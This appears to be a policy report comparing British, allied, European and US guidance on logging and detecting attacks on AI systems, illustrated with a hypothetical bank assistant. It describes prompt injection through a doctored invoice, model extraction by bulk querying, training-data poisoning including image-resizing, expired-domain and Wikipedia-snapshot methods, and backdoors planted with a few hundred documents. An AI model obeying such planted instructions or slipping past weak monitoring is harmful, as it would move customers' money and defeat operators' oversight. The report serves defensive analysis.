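The guidelines cover four stages of a system's life. During secure design, providers identify likely threats and restrict what the AI can do. Secure development covers suppliers, documentation and the protection of assets, including logs. Secure deployment covers access to the model, incident plans and testing before release. Secure operation and maintenance covers monitoring, updates and sharing lessons.

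### Behaviour and inputs

Most of the guidelines are in the present tense ("you document", "you monitor"), as if the provider already follows them, which makes each statement an expectation. The few places where the agencies write "could" therefore stand out.

In the passage on monitoring behaviour, the NCSC and its partners expect providers to measure outputs and performance well enough to see sudden and gradual changes that affect security, and to identify possible intrusions as well as natural data drift. They don't soften this expectation with "could". But this monitoring can only detect an attack that causes a large enough change to measure. If the bank's assistant normally prepares 2,000 payments a day, the one extra payment from the doctored invoice is unlikely to stand out.

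In the passage on inputs, the agencies expect providers to monitor and log queries and prompts, within the limits of privacy law, for compliance, audit, investigation and remediation. Nearly all of this can happen after an attack. The agencies add that this "could include explicit detection of out-of-distribution and/or adversarial inputs", which makes detection optional. A provider that stores every prompt and reads some of them each month, but never runs a detector, would still be following this guidance.

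The agencies add that detection could cover inputs that exploit data preparation, such as image resizing. Suppose the bank's system shrinks a photographed invoice from 4,000 by 4,000 pixels to 400 by 400 by keeping every tenth pixel in each direction. An attacker who alters only those 160,000 pixels, 1% of the original, can make the small picture show a different account number while the large one still looks roughly normal to a person. If the bank logs only the original upload, an investigator may see nothing wrong. The bank would need to keep the shrunken version too, or shrink the picture by a second method and compare the results.

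The guidelines are firmer about detection earlier, in the section on secure deployment. There the agencies expect providers to put controls on the query interface "to detect and prevent" attempts to access, modify or exfiltrate confidential information, and they note that attackers can reconstruct a model by querying it. So the agencies expect providers to detect the 100,000 queries that copy the bank's model, but let the bank decide whether to look for hidden instructions in an invoice. They do not explain the difference. One plausible reason is that copying a model produces a pattern of queries that a provider can count, while nobody could promise to recognise every hostile input.

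### Running a model that someone else developed

The NSA's *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024) expands on the last two stages of the 2023 guidelines. Seven agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand wrote it for organisations that deploy and operate AI systems developed by others. The NSA (2024) said it was meant to support defence contractors and the owners of National Security Systems, the US government's military and intelligence systems. Its instructions are written as commands ("Collect logs", "Establish alert systems"), but the introduction presents them as practices that organisations "should consider".

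The logs should cover inputs, outputs, errors and "intermediate states", a term the agencies do not define. For an assistant that uses tools, it could mean the documents the model retrieved and the calls it made before answering, which take little space to store and are very useful to an investigator. It could also mean the numbers the model computes internally, but few operators would keep all of these because they take up so much space. A fairly small language model might have 32 layers that each produce 4,096 numbers for every token. At two bytes a number, a 1,000-token conversation would take up about 260 megabytes, and 50,000 of them a day would take up 13 terabytes, compared with half a gigabyte for the text.

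The NSA and its partners name more warning signs than the 2023 guidelines do. They advise operators to watch for unauthorised changes to the model's architecture or settings, fraudulent logins, data drift, repetitive or high-frequency inputs, and attempts to draw data out of the model or collect its answers in bulk. They also recommend alerting administrators to "oracle-style" attempts, in which the attacker uses each reply as a hint for the next query. The copying attack on the bank would match several of these signs, but the invoice matches none of them clearly. The agencies mention prompt injection only as a reason to validate and clean inputs.

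The guidance is clearer about who responds. The person accountable for the organisation's cybersecurity should also be accountable for the security of its AI, so that an alert about the assistant does not get lost between the data scientists and the security team. Operators should be able to block a suspected user immediately, cut all incoming connections in a major incident, and return quickly to the last known good version. The NCSC's own principles covered speed in much less detail, but the allied agencies still set no time limit. Cutting all connections would also cut off every honest customer.

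They also recommend backups that nobody can alter, especially of logs, so that an intruder cannot erase the evidence. A bank would have to reconcile this with its duties to delete personal data, for example by giving the backups an expiry date.

### Tampered and drifting data

The NSA released the data guidance, *AI Data Security* (2025), on 22 May 2025. Six of the seven agencies behind the deployment guidance wrote it, all but the Canadian one. It is for organisations that use AI in their daily work, including US federal agencies, defence contractors and operators of critical infrastructure.

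The main record is a signed ledger of where data came from and how it changed. Users can add entries but not edit old ones, and whoever revises a dataset signs the revision. If the bank had kept such a ledger, the contractor's invented conversations would have entered it like any others. But once an auditor had found one, the ledger would have shown which other items came from the contractor.

A failed hash check should raise an alert, and the agencies describe an attack that such checks stop. Many image datasets are lists of web addresses, with the pictures left on their original sites. When a site's domain name expires, an attacker can buy it and replace the pictures, so people who download the dataset later receive pictures the curator never saw. The agencies estimate that effective poisoning by this method costs roughly $1,000, and as little as $60 for one dataset. If the curator stored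 a hash of every picture when compiling the list, the replacements fail the check and the downloader discards them. Pictures that a site has merely compressed also fail, so the downloader discards some good data too.

As with the bank's contractor, a hash can't reveal tampering that happened before it was computed. Wikipedia publishes a snapshot of its pages twice a month at known times, so an attacker can make false edits just before the snapshot, which will preserve them even if volunteers correct the live page minutes later. According to the analysis that the NSA cites, an attacker could have poisoned as much as 6.5 per cent of Wikipedia this way. The agencies advise collectors to randomise the order in which they copy pages, or to hold edits back until people have had time to review them, but acknowledge that reviewers may miss subtle changes.

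The agencies also advise organisations to run anomaly detection before each round of training, to find data points that differ statistically from the rest. This suits crude poisoning better than the bank's case, where the invented conversations resemble real ones in everything except the missing identity check. The agencies' advice to remove near-duplicates might work better, although they give it because repetition makes a model less accurate, not to detect poisoning. If the contractor produced a few hundred conversations from one template, a search for near-duplicates could find them together.

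The agencies also advised adding clean data until it outnumbers the poisoned examples, but five months later Souly, Rando and colleagues showed that a large amount of clean data offers little protection.

The NSA and its partners suggest that in a system in operation, gradual change probably means drift and abrupt, dramatic change probably means an attack. This rule of thumb is useful for deciding what to investigate first, but it is a weak test for attacks, partly because some of the agencies' own examples of drift are abrupt. In one, a data feed switches from miles to kilometres, which would change every distance at once without any attacker. A patient attacker can also make changes slowly enough to look like drift.

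### From provider to operator

| | November 2023 | April 2024 | May 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main reader | Providers, including those who build on another company's model | Operators of models that others developed | Organisations that use AI in daily work |
| Record | Inputs, outputs and performance | Inputs, outputs, intermediate states and errors | The origin of data and every signed change |
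| Alert | Changes in behaviour, attempts to extract information | Altered settings, repetitive or frequent queries, false logins, drift | Failed hashes, outlying data, abrupt changes |
| Who acts | The provider's trained responders | The operator's administrators and security team | Curators, developers and operators, each for their own data |

In 2023 the agencies gave the supplier much of the responsibility because its customers could not see enough. The 2024 guidance assigns detection to the operator, which should mainly demand a threat model, an account of the likely attacks, from the developer. This suits the intended readers, who run the model on their own premises or in a private cloud and can inspect its files. The NSA and its partners exclude organisations that only use AI systems deployed by others. The bank does not fit clearly into either group, because it deploys the assistant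 but the supplier runs the model.

The 2025 guidance places even more responsibility on the organisation that uses the data, which must ensure that the data contains no malicious material. Suppliers are to give assurances, and the NSA and its partners suggest requiring a formal certificate that a model's training data contained no known compromised data. Because the certificate covers only known compromises, a supplier that never searched its data could sign it honestly, so the bank should also ask how the supplier searched and what tests it ran. The agencies recommend that model providers supply such evidence if they can.

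When the model runs on the supplier's computers, the bank can see the text it sends, the answers it receives, the times of both, its customers' accounts and the tool calls. It cannot see the model's parameters, the values it computes internally or the supplier's other traffic, and it cannot check the model against a hash because it never receives the file. The bank could send the same 200 test questions every morning and compare the answers with the previous day's, which would reveal some unannounced changes. But it needs to know which version answered to tell tampering from a routine update. Under the NCSC guidelines, providers should help with this by offering numbered versions and previews of new ones.

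The agencies also expect providers to give customers "high-quality audit logs" at no extra charge. This may be the most valuable sentence in all three documents for the bank, which could use it to obtain records that only the supplier holds. But the agencies do not specify what the logs should contain or how quickly they should arrive. The bank would have to set those terms in its contract, for instance by requiring the supplier to provide the time, model version and filter result of each request within an hour.

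### What eighteen countries' agreement adds

A Reuters report carried by Insurance Journal (2023) described the guidelines as non-binding and mostly general. Jen Easterly, then CISA's director, told Reuters it still mattered that so many countries had affirmed that security comes before features, speed and cost at the design stage. The guidelines also let a supplier that sells to banks in Estonia, Japan and Nigeria work from one set of expectations, and none of those banks has to justify a request for logs as a purely local requirement. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI contributed to the guidelines, which makes it harder for large suppliers to call the expectations unrealistic. Later documents, including the European standard EN 304 223, built on the text.

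The joint guidelines are less precise than the NCSC's own principles. They cover detecting hostile inputs in half a sentence, while the principles give some explanation of query rates, throttling and confidence scores. SiliconANGLE's *Cross-government cybersecurity best practices announced for safer AI development* (2023) called the guidelines "a curious collection of common sense suggestions" that repeated familiar security advice.

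Some of the guidelines' vagueness comes from the state of the science. The NSA and its partners admit that they cannot yet prescribe precise methods for filtering bad data out of the training sets of large models, and describe the work as a "best-effort endeavor". The number of signatories is a less convincing explanation. The five-country and four-country documents are more detailed, but they also have narrower subjects and more specialised readers, and the NCSC set no thresholds even when it wrote alone.

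Wide agreement may also make guidelines slower to revise. Claire W wrote that the NCSC and CISA would review the guidelines regularly, but the Australian web edition, ACSC (2023), lists 27 November 2023 as both its publication date and its last update. In June 2026, the cybersecurity chiefs of the five countries behind the deployment guidance warned that assumptions about cyber risk can become outdated "in months, not years", according to Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* (2026). Allied agencies had issued a separate document on AI agents the month before.

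## The European standard EN 304 223

EN 304 223, ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), is a European standard for protecting AI systems from attack. It is based on a voluntary British code and keeps most of its wording. Operators who claim conformity have to log what their systems and users do, but the standard only recommends that they analyse the logs. An operator can therefore conform without looking for attacks in its live traffic, although other provisions require it to test models before use and to prepare for incidents.

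### From a British consultation to a European standard

The first draft appeared in *A call for views on the cyber security of AI*, a consultation that Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) held from 15 May to 9 August 2024. DSIT based the draft on the joint guidelines of November 2023, but used the "shall" and "should" of technical standards because it planned to submit the text to ETSI. It had commissioned a survey of 350 British businesses that used AI or were considering it. Of these, 47 per cent had no security practices specific to AI, and another 13 per cent were unsure.

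DSIT received 123 responses and summarised them in its *Government response on AI cyber security* (2025). Of those who answered the main question, 80 per cent supported the plan to publish a voluntary code first and a global standard later. A minority wanted the government to make the requirements mandatory at once. DSIT chose ETSI for the standard because industry has a key role there, its standards are free and its process is usually fast.

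DSIT published the final text, its *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025), on 31 January. In April ETSI issued a lightly edited version as a technical specification, TS 104 223, which ETSI (2025) described as 13 principles expanding to 72 "trackable" ones. The procedure for approving it as a European standard ran from 8 September to 8 December 2025, when ETSI adopted EN 304 223. National standards bodies then had until 30 September 2026 to publish it as a national standard and withdraw any conflicting standard. Adoption does not make the standard law, and EVS (2025), the Estonian standards body, lists no directive or regulation that it supports.

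The European standard left the April specification's clauses on monitoring unchanged but simplified what conformity requires. The specification listed 21 outside documents as "necessary" for applying the text, including corporate frameworks from Cisco and OpenAI. The European standard lists no necessary documents and presents all outside references as background, so a company has to meet only the requirements in the standard itself.

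### Changes to the detection clauses

The larger changes came earlier, between the draft of May 2024 and the Code of January 2025.

| Subject | Draft, May 2024 | Code, January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Logging | Operators should log all inputs and outputs | Operators shall log system and user actions |
| Analysing logs | Operators and developers should check that outputs remain as desired | Operators should check this and also look for anomalies and security breaches |
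| Internal states | Operators and developers should consider logging them | Operators and developers should monitor them where this could help security |
| Performance | Operators and developers should monitor it; the draft names four methods | Operators and developers should monitor it; the Code names no method |
| Limits on query rates | Developers should consider them | Rate limits are an example of the controls that developers shall apply to an API |
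| Public training data | Developers shall validate it, and those who control data should keep watching its source | Developers shall document where it came from |

The final logging clause uses "shall" where the draft used "should", but it covers less. DSIT attributed the new wording to "some confusion" over what "inputs and outputs" meant, but did not comment on the change of verb. The draft would have advised the bank to keep the full text of every message, whereas the Code requires a bank that claims to follow it to keep a record of actions, which may contain much less.

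The four methods in the draft were outlier detection, anomaly detection, novelty detection and open-set recognition. DSIT recommended them because they can flag an unusual input "without knowing what malicious input looks like". Open-set recognition lets a classifier reject an input that fits none of its categories, which would have helped with the soup recipe that the bank's classifier filed under lost cards. DSIT did not explain why it dropped the list, but it probably wanted to keep the Code from being too prescriptive, which is why it moved similar detail from other clauses into a separate guide.

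DSIT replaced the duty to check public training data with a duty to keep records. The draft clause would have been hard to meet, since no developer can read text from millions of websites and be sure it is harmless. But the new version also dropped the advice to keep monitoring the sources, which developers could have done for at least the most important ones.

### What operators have to log

Principle 12 covers monitoring and has four provisions. Only the one on logging (5.4.2-1) contains a "shall", compared with 49 of the 72 provisions in the standard as a whole.

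ETSI requires operators to log "system and user actions" to support security compliance, incident investigations and the repair of vulnerabilities. It does not define "log" or "action". On a narrow reading, the bank's log could show that a customer uploaded a document at 10:14 and that the assistant called the payment tool a few seconds later. On a wider reading, it would also contain the text of the document and of the assistant's answer.

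The British guide to the Code leans towards the narrow reading for chatbots. DSIT commissioned it from John Sotiropoulos, a security architect at the software company Kainos, and the NCSC reviewed the drafts. The *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* covers four imagined cases: a chatbot built on another company's model, a fraud detector, a company that sells access to its own large model, and a small organisation with an openly available model. For the chatbot, which closely resembles the bank's assistant, Sotiropoulos suggests logging times, session numbers and response times and keeping the logs for a year. He advises against logging full prompts or answers unless they are anonymised or explicitly needed for troubleshooting.

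This differs from the advice of David C at the NCSC, who told operators to log the model's full input and output. Times and session numbers would be enough to reveal an account that sends 100,000 queries. They would show the payment request that followed the doctored invoice, but not the hidden instruction, so an investigator could not tell whether the request came from the customer or the invoice.

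The clause's stated purpose partly remedies this problem. If a log cannot be used to investigate any likely incident, an assessor could reasonably conclude that the operator has not met the requirement. An operator that wants to keep less text could store full conversations for a short time, then keep only the times and session numbers.

The duty to log falls on operators, and an assistant may have more than one. ETSI counts as operators both companies that deploy a model within their own infrastructure and companies that provide deployment as a contractual service. The bank is an operator because it deploys the assistant. The supplier runs the model on its own computers for the bank, so it probably counts as an operator as well as a developer. If it did not, the firm duty to log would not cover the combined traffic of all the supplier's clients, where a copying campaign is easiest to see.

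### Analysing logs, internal states and performance

ETSI recommends that operators analyse their logs to check that the model still produces the desired outputs and "to detect anomalies, security breaches, or unexpected behaviour" (5.4.2-2). It sets no interval, but Sotiropoulos interprets "regularly" throughout his guide as anything from continuous checks for high risks to annual checks for low ones. For the chatbot, he suggests studying session logs for repeated failed answers and setting an alert for when failures exceed a threshold. The company that sells access to its model would look for sudden increases in requests about sensitive topics or attempts to get around its safeguards.

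These checks detect some attacks better than others. An attacker who tries thirty versions of an injection may cause enough failures to trigger the chatbot's alert. The doctored invoice may work the first time, and then the log records a success. A copying campaign may produce no failures, since the attacker wants good answers.

The standard next recommends monitoring the model's internal states where this could help with security (5.4.2-3). In the guide's chatbot case, the company takes no action because someone else operates the model and the existing logs are sufficient. The fraud detector's owner, however, can track how much the model relies on each kind of information, such as the amount or location of a transaction. One way to measure this is to shuffle the locations among past transactions and count how many more mistakes the model makes. Suppose shuffling cuts accuracy from 98 to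 90 per cent in January, but only from 98 to 97 per cent in June. By June the model makes little use of location, perhaps because customers travel more or fraudsters have learned to disguise where they are.

The last recommendation is to monitor performance over time for sudden or gradual changes that could affect security (5.4.2-4). Sotiropoulos suggests statistical tests for the fraud detector. If 4 per cent of 10,000 daily transactions normally come from abroad, the bank expects about 400, and on most days chance alone changes the number by fewer than 40. A day with 500 would be worth investigating, though either fraud or a holiday weekend could cause the increase.

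For the chatbot, he suggests tracking how often customers ask for a human, but he does not propose detecting drift, because the company does not train the model on users' prompts. The bank should not copy that answer, because it fine-tunes its assistant on past conversations, so its customers and its contractor can both influence later versions. Several of the guide's examples contain conditions like this, which an organisation could easily miss if it goes straight to the example with a familiar name.

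ETSI's own guide, *Guide to Cyber Security for AI Models and Systems* (TR 104 128, 2025), followed in May 2025. DSIT had intended the British guide as material for it, and both guides offer scenarios and examples for each provision. ETSI describes its scenarios as non-exhaustive. The ETSI guide is a technical report, and the verbs it lists for expressing provisions do not include "shall". Its examples can show an operator how to analyse logs, but they cannot make the analysis mandatory.

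### Conforming without reading the logs

Principle 12 has only one requirement, and a bank that logs every action in its assistant meets it even if nobody ever reads the log. DSIT confirms this reading for the Code, since it expects organisations that adhere to the Code to meet at least all the "shall" requirements.

The British guide appears to contradict this. Sotiropoulos writes that stakeholders "are expected" to follow every recommendation in the Code that applies to the type of model. A company that skips log analysis because nobody has time for it would fall short of that expectation. But the guide accompanies a voluntary code, and ETSI's drafting rules determine what the verbs in the European standard mean. A customer or a court could still cite the passage as evidence of what careful organisations do.

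### Firm duties in other principles

Several requirements outside Principle 12 also concern attacks, and an operator might not be able to meet all of them without some monitoring. The broadest is that developers and operators shall ensure that systems are designed and implemented "to withstand adversarial AI attacks" (5.1.2-2). Nobody who runs a language model could meet this literally, because no known design withstands every prompt injection, so an assessor would have to ask whether the design is reasonable for the threats. The bank could then argue that it can withstand an attack without detecting it, because it asks customers to confirm every payment to a new account, so the doctored invoice does no harm even if nobody notices it.

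The same clause may not cover copying. ETSI defines an adversarial attack as specially crafted input meant to cause errors or unintended outcomes, but someone copying the bank's assistant sends ordinary questions and wants correct answers.

A separate clause covers copying more directly. It requires a developer that offers an API, an interface through which other software can use the model, to apply controls that mitigate attacks through it (5.2.2-2). ETSI gives rate limits as an example. Enforcing a rate limit involves counting queries, so a developer that uses one is monitoring live activity, if only automatically. This is the closest the standard comes to a firm duty to monitor, although a developer may choose another control.

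In the bank's case, however, the duty falls on the supplier, which offers the API but is less able than the bank to see the attack. The bank normally sends the supplier 50,000 messages a day. If the attacker spreads 100,000 queries over thirty days, the total rises by about 3,300 a day, or less than 7 per cent. A limit high enough for the bank's traffic on a busy Monday would not stop this. The bank can see that one account is sending all the extra messages, but the clause on APIs does not clearly apply to the bank, because it offers an app in which people type.

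ETSI also requires developers to tell operators about threats they cannot resolve, and operators to tell end-users (5.1.3-2). The supplier would have to warn the bank that a document can contain instructions the model may follow, and the bank would have to warn its customers. The standard recommends, but does not require, that the warning include advice on how to address or monitor the threat.

Once the bank knows of the threat, however, it must analyse the threats to its system and apply controls to the risks it finds, taking account of cost and its tolerance for risk (5.1.3-1 and 5.1.3-1.3). If it relies on human oversight to control a risk, it must also maintain technical measures that make the oversight effective (5.1.4-3). A bank that has staff review suspicious payments would therefore have to keep the system that sends them those payments working. It could avoid this duty by choosing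 a control that doesn't rely on staff, such as removing the payment tool.

Developers shall also create an audit trail that covers the operation and management of models, datasets and prompts, partly to support incident response (5.1.2-3). Like the logging clause, this requirement produces evidence but does not oblige anyone to examine it. Developers and operators shall also create, test and maintain an incident management plan and a recovery plan (5.2.2-5). An incident management plan that starts only when a customer complains would still meet the requirement. Testing the plan may expose this weakness, for example if the bank rehearses its response to a copying attack and finds that nobody would raise the alarm.

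The standard requires developers and operators to publish a policy for outsiders to report vulnerabilities (5.2.2-4), whereas the NCSC only advises giving them a way to do so.

The standard is stricter about what happens before a system goes live. Developers and operators shall re-run evaluations on released models they intend to use (5.2.3-3). They shall also apply checks and "sanitisation" to data when designing a model, and again when revising it in response to user feedback or continuous learning (5.2.1-4.1). ETSI's definition of sanitisation includes removing malicious content. The bank would therefore have to check the contractor's conversations before fine-tuning on them. ETSI does not specify how thorough the checks must be, and a quick scan for offensive words would miss a few hundred polite conversations in which the assistant skips an identity check.

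Together, these duties require operators to do some checking, but they still allow an operator to test its model before deployment and never look at how customers or attackers use it afterwards.

### Finding poisoned data after training

ETSI warns that discovery of poisoned data in public training data "is likely to occur after training (if at all)". It therefore requires developers to document how they obtained public training data, where it came from and how they used it (5.2.4-2). ETSI recommends that the record include at least the source, such as the web address of a page, and the date and time of collection (5.2.4-2.1).

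The record helps when someone else discovers the attack. Suppose a researcher announces in June that an attacker controlled a website from 3 to 9 January and filled it with poisoned pages. The bank's supplier searches its records for the address. It has the clean versions if it collected the pages on 20 December, but probably the poisoned ones if it collected them on 5 January. In that case, it can remove the poisoned pages before the next round of training, find out which models were trained on them and test those models with the trigger, if the researcher has published it.

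Without such records, the supplier would have to search the text itself. Souly, Rando and colleagues needed only 250 poisoned documents to create a backdoor, and a large training set contains many millions of documents. If the researcher has identified the website but not the trigger, the supplier may not know what to search for. Given an address and a date, the supplier can find the documents with a simple query.

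The method has gaps. Because the address and date are only recommended, a developer might record "public web pages, 2025" and claim to have met the requirement. The supplier could then tell that it had probably used the website, but not whether it had copied the site during the attack. The clause also covers only publicly available data, which excludes conversations that the bank's contractor collected privately. For those, the bank must rely on the general audit trail, which is required to include datasets. Even a complete record of sources would not reveal an attack that nobody reported.

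### How an assessor could check Principle 12

A conformity assessment determines whether an organisation meets a standard. Sotiropoulos left the subject out of the British guide because standards bodies write separate specifications for it. ETSI's specification is TS 104 216, which EN 304 223 describes as guidance on evaluating and validating AI systems against the standard's provisions. In January 2026, WiredGov, a public-sector news site, reported that TS 104 216 was still in development.

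The logging requirement is fairly easy to check whatever the procedure. An assessor could upload a harmless test document to the bank's assistant, ask it to prepare a payment, cancel the payment, and then look for each step in the log. For a harder test, the assessor could pick a conversation from three months earlier and ask the bank to reconstruct what happened. This would show whether the log can support an investigation, which is part of its stated purpose.

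For the recommendations, an assessor could record whether the bank analyses its logs, how often and with what results. A customer would learn much more from those notes than from a certificate that only confirmed conformity, because a supplier that has never opened its logs could receive the same certificate as one with analysts on duty all night.

### Whether analysis should be a requirement

The first argument for leaving detection as a recommendation is cost. Of 65 organisations that answered DSIT's question about costs, 62 per cent expected the Code to have financial or other effects on them, though very few gave figures. Some doubted they could find people with the necessary skills. The standard applies to a small shop with a chatbot as well as to a bank, and a shop that receives forty messages a day may gain little from a formal programme of analysis.

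Detection methods were also immature. In its consultation, DSIT called research on AI security "nascent". Researchers at Queen's University Belfast analysed 415 sources for the department, and only 28 per cent came from industry. A requirement to detect attacks would have been impossible to meet in full, and companies might have responded by buying detection products without checking that they worked. The false alarms would have taken time away from limiting what the assistant can do.

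Privacy is also a reason to be cautious about a firm duty to analyse, which could lead operators to keep more text for longer, despite the guide's advice to log as little personal data as possible.

If the bank has to keep the log anyway, privacy is also a reason to check it. An unread log still contains personal data that a thief could steal, so customers bear that risk without the protection that analysis would give them. The bank can run many useful checks without reading any messages, such as counting queries per account or failed calls to the payment tool.

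Such counts also weaken the argument that detection methods are immature. Nobody can reliably recognise every hidden instruction, but banks have counted unusual transactions for decades. It is also odd that ETSI only recommends looking at a log, which every operator can do, when it requires systems to withstand attacks, which nobody can achieve in some cases. Voluntary advice is likely to have the least effect on the organisations that need it most, such as the 47 per cent in DSIT's survey that had no security practices for AI.

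ETSI could have required analysis without prescribing a method. Provision 5.2.3-2 does something similar by letting operators choose a poorly documented model if they can justify the decision in writing. A similar clause for Principle 12 could require operators to record what they examine in their logs, how often, and why that is enough. The shop could write that its owner reads the week's conversations on Friday, and the bank could write that software checks every payment before it is sent. Some operators would write "once a year" and still conform, but their customers could ask to see the record before signing a contract.

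## NIST's guidance in the United States

NIST is a research and standards agency in the US Department of Commerce. It doesn't inspect or fine companies, and private companies can generally choose whether to follow its security guidance. Its guidance on attacks against AI systems has three parts: a taxonomy of the attacks, a framework describing the outcomes that good security work achieves, and a catalogue of controls, which are specific measures for achieving those outcomes. Federal agencies have to use the catalogue. NIST had not finished the AI-specific versions of the framework and the catalogue by early December 2026, so its most detailed advice on detecting attacks on models was still in draft.

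NIST's taxonomy, framework and catalogue all apply to the 100,000 queries that copy the bank's model. The taxonomy calls the attack model extraction and gives it a number. One outcome in the framework is that an organisation monitors its software and data for signs of trouble. The catalogue contains a control on automated tools for real-time analysis. NIST's draft for AI systems lists the number for model extraction beside that control, so a security team can look up one from the other.

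NIST's recent pages use "super intelligence" and "SI" in place of "artificial intelligence" and "AI". An executive order of 29 September 2026 required federal departments and agencies to make this change, according to NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*. NIST has not altered its earlier publications. The new term covers the same systems as the old one, including simple programs that predict when a machine will need maintenance, and does not imply that they are more intelligent than people.

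### A vocabulary of attacks

NIST first published its taxonomy of attacks in January 2024, as voluntary guidelines for people who design, develop, deploy, evaluate or govern AI systems. The latest final edition dates from March 2025. The taxonomy sorts attacks by the type of machine learning, the stage of the system's life when the attack happens, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

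These distinctions help with detection because they suggest looking in the dataset for the contractor's attack and in the conversations and tool calls for the doctored invoice. The attackers also have different capabilities. The invoice's author could put text in front of the model but had no account at the bank, so blocking the account that uploaded the invoice would punish only the victim.

On 9 November 2026, NIST published a draft of the next edition, SP 2400-102, and invited comments until 18 December. The draft focuses on attacks on AI agents, systems in which a model plans and takes actions through software tools (NIST, 2026). It has a separate index for these attacks so that other documents can refer to each one precisely. The bank's assistant is a simple agent because it can look up transactions and prepare payments. Someone who tricks it may therefore get a payment, rather than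 just the bad answer an assistant without tools would give.

The taxonomy pairs attacks with mitigations, measures that make an attack less likely or less harmful. It doesn't require anyone to detect attacks, since its purpose is to give other standards a common language. But Hamin and colleagues include methods for "managing the consequences" of attacks, which are needed because prevention can fail.

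A later outline, released in January 2026, makes the role of detection clearer (NIST, 2026). It maps the attacks and mitigations in the 2025 edition to controls in NIST's catalogue. Three of its eleven example controls involve looking for attacks: one for attempts to overload a system, one for unauthorised commands and one for suspicious activity in general. The others mostly concern prevention and preparation, such as limiting access and testing a model before release.

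The outline also cites the taxonomy's observation that attackers extract more from a model when they start with more specific and complete information. This is a reason to take early probing seriously, even when it fails. If an attacker's first fifty questions reveal only the format of the bank's customer records, the next fifty can be much more specific.

### Outcomes for organisations that use AI

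The middle layer builds on NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, a voluntary guide to managing security risks in any technology. The Framework has six functions: Govern, Identify, Protect, Detect, Respond and Recover. NIST divides them into 106 subcategories, each describing an outcome in one sentence. A Community Profile applies the Framework to a particular setting. The *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) is the one for AI, and NIST released a preliminary draft of it in December 2025.

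The Profile is meant for any organisation that uses AI, whether it builds or buys it, including both the bank and its supplier. It covers three subjects: securing AI systems, using AI to defend against attacks, and resisting attackers who use AI. Only the first is about attacks on models. Megas and colleagues give each subcategory a separate rating and advice for each subject.

The ratings run from 1 to 3. A 1 marks a high-priority outcome, which an organisation should typically address first. A 2 means moderate priority, and a 3 means "foundational", which the drafters stress does not mean low priority. The ratings reflect how urgent an outcome is, regardless of how hard it is to achieve. Megas and colleagues call the rating process subjective and expect organisations to adjust the ratings to their own risks.

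EN 304 223 requires operators to log but only recommends that they analyse the logs. The Framework, which is voluntary, separates these activities more clearly. Logging belongs to the Protect function, while monitoring and analysis are the two categories of Detect, whose overall outcome is that "possible cybersecurity attacks and compromises are found and analyzed". An organisation that stores its logs but never examines them has achieved the logging outcome, but it cannot claim to have achieved Detect.

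Logging is a high priority for all three subjects. For securing AI systems, Megas and colleagues advise organisations to record some unusual items, including the thresholds of their detectors. Suppose the bank lowers the threshold on its message classifier from 0.7 to 0.5 in March because staff are tired of false alarms. In April, a hostile message with a top probability of 0.6, which the old threshold would have caught, gets through. If the bank logged the threshold in force that day, an investigator can see that the detector worked as configured and that the new setting was the problem. Without that entry, the bank might replace a working detector.

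### The Detect function

Detect has eleven subcategories. The table gives their ratings and the advice specific to securing AI systems. Codes beginning with DE.CM concern monitoring, and those beginning with DE.AE concern analysis.

| Subcategory | Outcome | Priority | AI-specific advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| DE.CM-01 | Monitor networks | 2 | Track and log AI traffic separately from other traffic |
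| DE.CM-02 | Monitor the physical environment | 3 | None |
| DE.CM-03 | Monitor staff activity and use of technology | 2 | Look for adverse events and leaks of sensitive data when staff use AI tools |
| DE.CM-06 | Monitor outside service providers | 1 | None |
| DE.CM-09 | Monitor hardware, software and data | 1 | Track the AI's actions; inputs and outputs are optional |
| DE.AE-02 | Analyse possible adverse events | 2 | Characterise events such as hostile inputs |
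| DE.AE-03 | Correlate information from several sources | 3 | None |
| DE.AE-04 | Estimate impact and scope | 3 | None |
| DE.AE-06 | Inform authorised staff and tools | 3 | None |
| DE.AE-07 | Use threat intelligence in the analysis | 3 | None |
| DE.AE-08 | Declare an incident when events meet set criteria | 3 | None |

The draft gives no AI-specific advice for seven of the eleven subcategories, and for most of those seven it says that standard cybersecurity practices apply. The two subcategories with a high rating are both on monitoring, and five of the six on analysis have the lowest rating.

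The most important entry for attacks on models is DE.CM-09. Megas and colleagues point out that AI can create data and write and run its own code without human involvement, so operators need new monitoring to track what it does. They say only that operators "may" monitor inputs and outputs for hostile inputs or anomalous behaviour.

This division suits the bank's assistant fairly well, because the payment request that follows the doctored invoice is an action, so the bank would track it. It suits a simpler chatbot that only answers questions much less well. Such a chatbot takes no actions worth tracking, so an attack on it will appear only in its inputs and outputs, which its operator may choose not to monitor.

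In their advice on AI security tools, Megas and colleagues list some warning signs that would also help here: unexpected changes to files, unexpected calls to other software, and programs generated by the AI. Any of the three would be alarming in the bank's assistant, since it doesn't need to write programs to explain mortgages.

The high rating for outside providers (DE.CM-06) is harder to apply. NIST gives it because many organisations now rely on other companies for AI services, but it says the methods for monitoring such providers "remain the same" and adds only general advice to log requests, responses and relevant metrics. This seems too optimistic. Ordinary monitoring can show the bank whether the service is available and how quickly it responds, but it won't reveal that the supplier has replaced the model with one that more readily follows instructions in documents, because the new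 model may be just as fast and reliable. Regular test questions are a better way to detect such a change.

NIST advises separating AI traffic from other traffic (DE.CM-01) so that it is possible to tell whether a person or an AI system caused an event. The bank could do this by giving the assistant its own login to the payment system instead of letting it use the customer's. The log would then show that the assistant had requested the payment. The bank would still need the text of the conversation to find out what prompted the request.

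### Analysis and incidents

The low rating for correlation (DE.AE-03) is questionable. A copying campaign spread over many accounts and several of the supplier's clients is visible only to someone who combines their records. Security teams already combine records from their own firewalls and servers, which may be why the drafters saw nothing new to say. But before the bank and the supplier can combine their records, they have to agree on what they may share and on a common way to refer to a customer without revealing who it is.

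For organisations that use AI in cyber defence, Megas and colleagues rate the same outcome as a high priority, and explain that data from several logs helps AI tools find anomalies. They also advise these organisations to feed research on attacks against machine learning, and reports from red teams, into their detection systems. This advice would help anyone who protects a model, but readers would miss it if they read only the advice on securing AI systems. The NCSC's 2022 table had a similar drawback because it directed different readers to different principles.

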